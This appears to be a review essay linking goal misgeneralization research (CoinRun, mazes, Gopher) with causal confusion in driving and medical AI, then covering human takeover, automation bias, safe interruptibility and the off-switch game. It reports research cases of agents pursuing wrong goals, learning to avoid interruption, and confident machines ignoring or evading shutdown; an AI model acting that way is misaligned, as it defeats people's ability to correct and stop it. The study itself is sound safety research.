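Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels, where it could earn points only by collecting the coin, which was worth ten. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so it seems to have collected coins mostly by bumping into them.

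Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin". When they let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running right in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values when the agent was at the wall, so it had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions.

In a second experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers meant shape.

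The cue doesn't have to fit the training data perfectly. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

### Two explanations of the same data

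Shah and colleagues give a general description that fits all three cases. Training selects one function from a large family, and two functions in that family can both score well on the training data but give different outputs on new data. Which one training selects depends on chance and on which is easier for the network to learn.

| Case | Intended rule | Rule that also fitted | What separates them |
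|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated driver | Brake for the pedestrian | Brake when the light is on | The network controls the brake |
| Pneumonia detector | Look for signs of disease | Use the hospital's typical rate | Images come from a third hospital |
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right | The coin is somewhere else |

The two rules fit the training data equally well only in CoinRun. In Pong, the network with the misleading cue made better predictions, and in the Mount Sinai and NIH data, a patient's hospital helped predict pneumonia. Standard training therefore rewarded using the cue in both cases, and using it made the model look better on held-out data from the same source.

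The cases differ more in how the system fails. A driving model that brakes only when the brake light is already on cannot begin to brake, and a detector whose cue is missing ranks patients less accurately. The CoinRun agent still dodges obstacles as skilfully as before, but it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tried their formal test for this difference in a small gridworld. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But these were scripted paths in a very simple world, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger ones.

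The boundary is less clear for medical images. Shah and colleagues list the pneumonia detector as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect hospital" as the wrong goal. That seems doubtful, because the detector still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where every image came from the same hospital, so it must have used other information too. Shah and colleagues also want examples to show near-optimal performance on some other task in the new setting, and nobody had shown that the detector did anything well in Indiana.

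### Where the alignment papers got the idea

The CoinRun paper cites neither de Haan nor Zech. It traces its concern to public discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in 2016, before either study appeared. It credits a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues and a forum post by Vladimir Mikulik as perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong objective. Hubinger's paper came out a month after de Haan's paper on causal confusion. Alignment researchers discussed the problem as "inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

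The experiments have the same origins. One of the mazes is based on an idea Hubinger posted on the Alignment Forum, and the keys and chests came from a post there by Matthew Barnett. The AI Safety Camp programme brought the CoinRun paper's original authors together.

Langosco and colleagues also cite general research on shortcuts and spurious correlations, including a survey by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that uses the pneumonia detector as an example. Medical AI may therefore have had a slight indirect influence on their work.

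Shah and colleagues cite Zech in an appendix, alongside a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The Zech citation is background, since their argument would stand without it. They do not cite de Haan.

Alignment researchers therefore discovered in parallel that a network can learn the wrong cue, and did not take the idea from driving or medicine. It is harder to call their discovery strictly independent, because De Haan's co-authors were at Berkeley while Shah was a doctoral student there, and any influence through conversation would not appear in citations. The new claim in the alignment papers was that a system that keeps its skills while pursuing the wrong goal is a separate kind of failure, and possibly a much more dangerous one.

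The term "causal confusion" entered AI alignment writing in 2022, when Robert Kirk and David Krueger took it from de Haan's paper for an Alignment Forum post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*. The post presents causal confusion as one possible cause of goal misgeneralization. Krueger had co-written the CoinRun paper on goal misgeneralization, and Kirk had commented on a draft of it.

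Its main argument is that more varied data may not be enough. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time otherwise, and the model has no weather data. In a place where 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25). In a place where only 20% of those days are sunny, they buy it 38% of the time. A model trained on an equal mixture of data from both places would predict about 58% and be wrong in each. It might also recommend getting people to wear shorts in order to sell more ice cream.

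Readers of the post objected that a large model could infer the weather from other clues, or learn about cause and effect from the many texts that discuss it. One argued that as models grow, they should replace shallow patterns with the true structure, which explains more of the data. Kirk and Krueger replied that a model might hypothesize a hidden cause but could not confirm it without labels or experiments. The objections are strongest for causes that people have already written about. They are less reassuring once a model begins to act, because its training data may not include its own actions.

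### Remedies

For driving and other imitation tasks, de Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes by experiment:

1. Describe each situation with n separate variables. Each may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations.
2. Train one network that can act on any chosen combination and ignore the other variables.
3. Let different versions control the system and compare their scores, or ask the expert about the situations in which the versions disagree most.
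4. Keep the version that does best.

On the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right variables. The version that queried the expert also needed far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method, in which the expert labels situations the learner gets into. To do as well, DAgger needed hundreds of queries for the car and tens of thousands for the robot. But querying the expert did not work on the Atari games, and trial runs on a public road would be unsafe with a driving model that may have learned the wrong cue.

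*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticised the method for relying on simplified settings with an artificial cue. Its own method deals only with copying the previous action, but needs no trial runs during training. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the network away from irrelevant parts of the image by using records of where a person was looking. These fixes are useful for particular faults, but according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that any of the specialised fixes transfers from one form of the problem to another.

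Zech's results show that pooling data from several hospitals, the obvious remedy in medicine, can create the shortcut. The pooled detector had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815 compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for detectors trained at one hospital, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. But its internal score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it would do elsewhere. In the experiment, equalising the rate of disease across the pooled hospitals removed that gap.

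A model used at only one hospital can still learn the wrong cue. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in a ward, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, from those taken in the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second data set that came from the same institution as the first but extended almost a year later, though such a drop can have causes other than a shortcut.

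Zech and colleagues recommend testing at a variety of hospitals, which would expose many of these problems but may miss a cue that is the same everywhere. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a detector can learn to look for the tube. It could then pass tests at many hospitals while missing untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Alignment researchers mainly varied the training environment. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level was enough to make their agent look for coins throughout it. In the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues, however, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In both cases, the designers already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone could anticipate all the relevant changes for a powerful system, and cite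 the image classifiers as evidence that people fail at this even on simpler tasks.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to reduce the need for foresight. Regret is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 10,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most ten points in that level, or 0.001 points on average across all levels, which ordinary training may never correct. Training that minimises the worst regret counts the full ten points. In gridworlds, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the best policy. They still need a generator that can produce a level that exposes the wrong cue.

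There is little sign that remedies crossed between the fields. Kirk and Krueger describe de Haan's method and judge its assumptions infeasible in general. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several functions that fit the training data and consulting a person when the functions disagree. This closely resembles how de Haan's method chooses questions for the expert, but Shah and colleagues credit the idea to general work on classifiers that abstain. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model to provide the corrective feedback.

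The study of causal confusion spread to preference learning, a method central to alignment. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which models of human preferences learned the wrong cues in three robot tasks, even when trained on many comparisons. Kirk and Krueger were less impressed because they thought limited data and the lack of pretraining could explain the result.

### Language models

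Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out a sum. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before answering correctly. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before giving an answer.

More recent research concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. The two are similar in that examples of bad medical advice fit both "give bad advice about medicine" and "be harmful",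 and questions on other subjects show which one the model learned. But Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as arising despite correct feedback, whereas these models learn from bad examples.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety training, according to work by Qi and colleagues that the same 2026 paper cites. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which cites Shah and colleagues, reports that such fine-tuning can also break a model's ability to judge which information is private in a given context. These cases are closer to the CoinRun problem because nothing is wrong with the examples themselves. The alignment term has also spread beyond research papers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both original studies.

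Research that began with the brake light now extends to robots that follow written instructions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites studies in which such robots tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and largely ignored changes in the wording. One explanation is that the image overrides the short instruction because it contains so much more information. The paper also notes that some researchers reject the label "causal confusion" and blame the shift in inputs that occurs when a system acts on its own predictions. In the system the paper studies, part of the network can match the expert perfectly by copying its input, so no number of additional demonstrations would remove this shortcut.

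## Handing control back to a person

Uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs are often used to determine when a machine should pass a decision to a person. This helps only if the person is paying attention, understands the situation and can act in time. Psychologists doubted all three long before cars that could steer themselves went on sale. Alignment researchers instead began by worrying that a capable machine might not let anyone take control from it.

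### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in process plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator stands by for emergencies. Bainbridge argued that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including rescuing the process when the computer fails, which takes more skill than running it normally. But operators who only watch get no practice, so their skills decline. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

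Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

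Bainbridge's most serious objection applies directly to AI. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more into account, the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task". The problem is close to what Amodei and colleagues later called scalable oversight, though their 2016 agenda does not cite her.

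She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

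*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues, in reply to Bainbridge, that human variability is an asset that most safety measures depend on. This is a reason to be cautious about accident reports, which describe the times people failed to step in but leave out most of the times they prevented a crash.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the first version of its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The levels specify what the software does and what it leaves to the person.

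| Level | What the software does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and take over without being asked |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can reach a safe stop unaided | Nothing in those conditions |
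| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

At Level 2, the driver has to monitor the system, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to monitor it but may have to take over after they have stopped following the traffic.

To measure how long people take to resume control, researchers interrupt them in driving simulators. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one, so a warning timed for the quickest driver could come too late for the slowest.

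Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies to find out what affects how quickly drivers take over. People took over sooner, on average, if they had no handheld device or visual task, had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, or received a sound or vibration instead of only a visual alert. They also took over sooner in urgent situations. A short takeover time is therefore not always a good sign, since it may only mean that the driver had to hurry.

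Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), later pointed out limits of this evidence in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and the analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well. It also used average times, whereas collisions involve unusually slow drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers fall even further behind when the average rises.

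### Williston and Tempe

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, struck a lorry's trailer that was crossing its path near Williston, Florida. The car passed underneath the trailer, and its driver died. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* opens with this crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board calculated that the Tesla driver and the lorry driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), found no sign that the Tesla driver braked, steered or knew the lorry was there. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes, and he always responded before it escalated to a second, louder chime.

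The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. In the manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on limited-access roads, but the software let them use it elsewhere. The system monitored attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which reveals very little about where a driver is looking.

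The second crash involved a test car and a paid operator. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
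| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian comes within an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for a second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking and to give the operator time to take control. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

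The operator had been streaming a video throughout the trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Research on automation predicts complacency in this situation, because people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had also turned off Volvo's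 built-in emergency braking.

Uber later restored the second operator and Volvo's braking system, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. These changes address the person, the software and the company together. The problem extended beyond this crash. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a US investigation of at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The common theme in the eventual recall was a system that did too little to keep drivers attentive or to prevent its use in unsuitable conditions, rather than a single reproducible fault.

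### Clinicians who agree with the machine

A clinician can accept a wrong answer from a computer even when evidence in plain view contradicts it. Researchers call this tendency to follow a machine's suggestions "automation bias."

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists defer to wrong suggestions in 2023, by asking 27 of them to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The system suggested the wrong category for 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was correct, and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A product that was wrong this often would be unlikely to reach a clinic, but a reliable one would give radiologists many more reasons to trust it than the ten correct suggestions they saw before the test.

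In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. They studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period, but a fall of that size matters in cancer screening.

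These findings make it risky to count a clinician as an independent check. If a model and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the radiologist always agrees with the model, they still miss 10%.

### Machines that accept interruption

Alignment researchers studied how a machine responds to a person taking control. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considered an agent that learns by trial and error and that people sometimes have to stop. They asked how to keep it from learning to avoid or seek these interruptions.

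"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The designers still want it to fetch boxes, but the interruptions have changed what it learns.

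Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as part of its task. The agent should then learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning method:

- **Q-learning** updates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next. If someone forces a different choice, the estimate still uses the best one, so the method is already safely interruptible.
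- **Sarsa** uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Forced actions therefore affect its estimates, and it can learn to avoid the places where people interrupt it. Replacing the forced action in the update with one that the agent would have chosen for itself solves the problem.

The proofs concern what happens after unlimited learning. The results for these two methods also assume that the world is finite, that the agent can always get from one state to any other, and that the designers have given it the correct reward. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They state that their model includes the chance that the agent obeys once someone presses the button, but not the chance that anyone presses it.

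This is one part of a larger problem called corrigibility. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a corrigible agent as one that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. In 2015, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, with Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

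### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an incentive for a machine to keep its off switch. The game is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The machine moves first and can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its choices have these expected values:

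- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Defer to an attentive person:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Here Δ is 6. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The robot accepts the switch because the person's choice is information about its own goal.

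Now suppose the person pays attention with probability q, and the action goes ahead if they don't. Deferring is then worth 6q − 2(1 − q), or 8q − 2, which beats switching off only if q is greater than 0.25. If the action instead waits for approval, and an inattentive person leaves it waiting, deferring is worth 6q.

| Chance that the person is attentive | Action proceeds unless stopped | Action waits for approval |
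|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

A system's default behavior matters most when the person supervising it is paying little attention. A moving car can't use the safer default of waiting for permission to continue.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a different kind of human error. In their model, the person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means less reliable choices. If β is 10, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 3.4. These errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the bad outcome were −200 instead of −20, the person would almost never allow it. The operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, not misjudging a close decision, and the danger ahead did not make her look back.

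*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes this restriction, partly because the original assumptions were usually unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and irrationality, and can therefore cover inattention. But the robot makes only one decision in the original game, so the model cannot show a person's attention fading over 50,000 uneventful trips.

The incentive to defer can also disappear when the machine is confident. Suppose the action is good 99% of the time, and an attentive person always stops a bad action but also mistakenly stops 5% of good ones. Acting is then worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so the machine would do better by ignoring the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.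 But they warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, because it would ignore a competent adult for the same reason.

The person needs information as well as attention. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot may know things that the person does not, and it sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. This comes close to Bainbridge's point about asking people to check a computer that takes more into account than they can, but the 2024 paper does not cite hers.

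Driving researchers could also question the value of 0 for switching off. Bainbridge had noted that nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight, so it has to be stabilised. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stop as a precaution and block emergency crews. If switching off were worth −3 in the example above, it would be worse than acting, which is worth −2. Deferring to someone who was attentive even occasionally would then be better than either.

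The early alignment papers show little sign of using research on drivers. Orseau and Armstrong cite no work on driving or human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite nothing on driver attention, although they use a self-driving car as an example and thank the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which supports research on automated driving, for funding. Nor did alignment researchers independently rediscover the core idea of the driving research, because they wanted to know what would make a machine give up control, whereas driving researchers wanted to know whether people could take it in time.

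### Two conditions for a successful stop

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticise alignment research for neglecting the first of these questions. They apply three problems from the 2016 agenda to real incidents, including the crashes in Williston and Tempe. They argue that the problem in both crashes was how people engaged with a safety feature, not whether the feature worked. The Tesla driver could override the car, and Uber could monitor its operators. They conclude that research focused on a developer's control over rewards and training leaves out how companies and users behave.

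Their account differs from the NTSB's findings in two places. They give Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. They also describe the Tesla driver as "bewildered and terrified", but the NTSB found no indication that he was aware of the danger. Neither error undermines their main argument. However, their account separates people from technology too sharply, since the NTSB also concluded that Uber's restrictions on emergency braking had increased the risk.

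Alignment researchers could reply that they were asking a different question. Raji and Dobbe describe the Tesla driver's ability to override the car as safe interruptibility. But Orseau and Armstrong used that term for a learning system that does not come to avoid being interrupted, and nothing suggests that the Tesla or the Uber car had learned to resist its driver. Raji and Dobbe also compare the Tempe crash to "absent supervision". Alignment researchers use that term for a system that behaves differently when nobody is watching, but Uber's car would have driven the same way whether or not its operator was looking.

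The crashes therefore show a limit of interruptibility research without being evidence against it. A stop succeeds only if the person acts in time and the machine complies. If an operator notices only one emergency in four, even a perfectly compliant machine will stop in only one in four. Nor can a perfectly attentive operator stop a machine that always evades the switch. With today's cars, the main problem is that the person doesn't act in time. With an AI agent capable enough to interfere with its supervision, the machine's compliance would matter too.

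### Learning when to defer

A system can also learn which decisions to hand to a person. The usual method is to ask the person whenever the model is highly uncertain, but the person may find the same cases difficult. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method they called learning to defer, which trains the model to account for the person's accuracy as well as its own uncertainty.

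Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed the idea in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If the only aim is to get the answer right, the system should defer when

P(person is right | x) > max_y P(y | x)

The system should hand input x to a person when the person's chance of being right on x is higher than the probability the model gives its best answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure about each of two X-rays. If radiologists are right 95% of the time on images like the first and 65% on images like the second, the system should hand only the first to a radiologist. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would treat both X-rays the same way.

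Mozannar and Sontag trained a network to defer to an expert by adding "ask the expert" to its list of possible answers. The training objective rewards that answer on examples where the expert was right. They proved that this objective leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

A team that included Google DeepMind researchers applied a related method to medical images in 2023. Their system, CoDoC, works with an existing diagnostic model. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis. From these it learns which scores to trust and when to ask the clinician instead. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual process of two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers.

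These results came from past cases, in which clinicians had made their decisions without CoDoC. In use, they would mainly see the cases on which the model was unreliable. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Clinicians who rarely saw ordinary scans might lose some of the accuracy that CoDoC relied on, and its estimates of their accuracy would then be out of date.

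The closest match in alignment research also comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues studied how people and AI can check the factual accuracy of a model's output. They used the AI rater's confidence to decide whether to use its rating or a person's, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too heavily, much as Dratsch's radiologists had. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

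CoDoC and this study used closely related methods, and researchers at the same company worked on both. Contact between them would have been easy, but that does not show that one borrowed from the other. A clearer link is the older research on classifiers that abstain, which learning to defer extends and which Shah and colleagues had credited.

The method is harder to use on the systems that worry alignment researchers most because, like the probes that catch repeated errors, it needs cases with known answers. It also needs a confidence score that the model has no reason to manipulate.

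### Approving what an agent does

Companies now sell AI agents that write code, browse websites and change files, and must decide when an agent should ask permission. Some researchers have described the choices as levels, much like those for cars. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked AI systems by ability and separately by autonomy. They borrowed explicitly from the levels of driving automation, writing that they hoped their framework would be useful in the same way.

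Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents in 2025, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As in the SAE scheme, the person does less at each level. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had already described ten levels of automation in 1978, in research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, so the resemblance alone does not show that the idea came from cars. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a choice separate from ability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval.

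Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent, provides some evidence of what people do with that choice. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, much as drivers do when they turn on a Level 2 system. The interruptions show that some users were still paying attention, but they don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

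The influence of the driving levels on this work is easier to document than any influence of takeover experiments. Bainbridge's paper has reached some of the people who build these systems through *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog post that applies it to people who monitor agents doing office work. The post is an argument by analogy with no measurements of its own, and Bainbridge's examples came from process plants and aircraft, not cars.

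The off-switch game shows why requiring approval can protect people less than it seems to. Waiting for approval is worth 6q only if inattentive people leave the request unanswered. If they click "allow" without reading it, the value falls to 8q − 2, the same as if the action had gone ahead by default. A click is also weak evidence of attention, because people can click a button without paying attention, just as they can rest a hand on a Tesla's steering wheel without watching the road.

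A developer could measure a user's attention directly by occasionally inserting a harmless request that the user should refuse. Bainbridge considered something similar for plant operators and advised against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A developer could reduce that risk by telling users in advance and identifying each test right afterwards. The tests would still need to be rare, or users might learn to watch for them and miss a real problem that looked different.

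## Learning goals from people, with driving as the test bed

In the off-switch game, the machine defers because the person's choice gives it information about what the person wants. Researchers had been working on ways to collect such information since around 2000, and many tested their methods on simulated cars.

### Inferring a reward from two minutes of driving

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each situation, and an agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, then both at Berkeley, published algorithms for it in 2000.

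Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example of a task that people can do but can't easily score. They could drive competently, but they did not believe they could state exactly how much a safe following distance matters compared with, for example, speed or a slight preference for the middle lane.

They assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Their simulator had 15 features. Five recorded which lane the car was in, or which side of the road it had left, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The weights w are unknown. Each way of driving, or policy π, produces an average total for every feature:

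µ(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t)]

Here γ is slightly below 1, so later moments count for less. The value of the policy is w · µ(π). Starting from an arbitrary policy, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals, µ_E, from a demonstration.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, and add it to the list.
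4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is close to zero.

This works because of the inequality |w · µ(π) − w · µ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖. If a policy's totals are within ε of the expert's, its score is also within ε of the expert's for any true weights of length at most 1. The algorithm can therefore match a driver without learning the driver's weights.

One of the two researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them very bad. The car always went faster than the traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

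| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstration | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid crashes, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
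| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

In the last two rows, both demonstrations spent 6% of the time in collision, but one driver was aiming at other cars and the second didn't care about them. The learned weights reflect this difference, though Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory makes guarantees only about performance, not about the weights.

By 2017 driving was a familiar enough test that the new highway simulator in *Designed for Flexibility* (2017) reproduced the set-ups of three earlier papers, including this one. But demonstrations are limited because people can only show a car how they drive, which may not be how they want it to drive. In one experiment, participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but believed the style they had picked was theirs.

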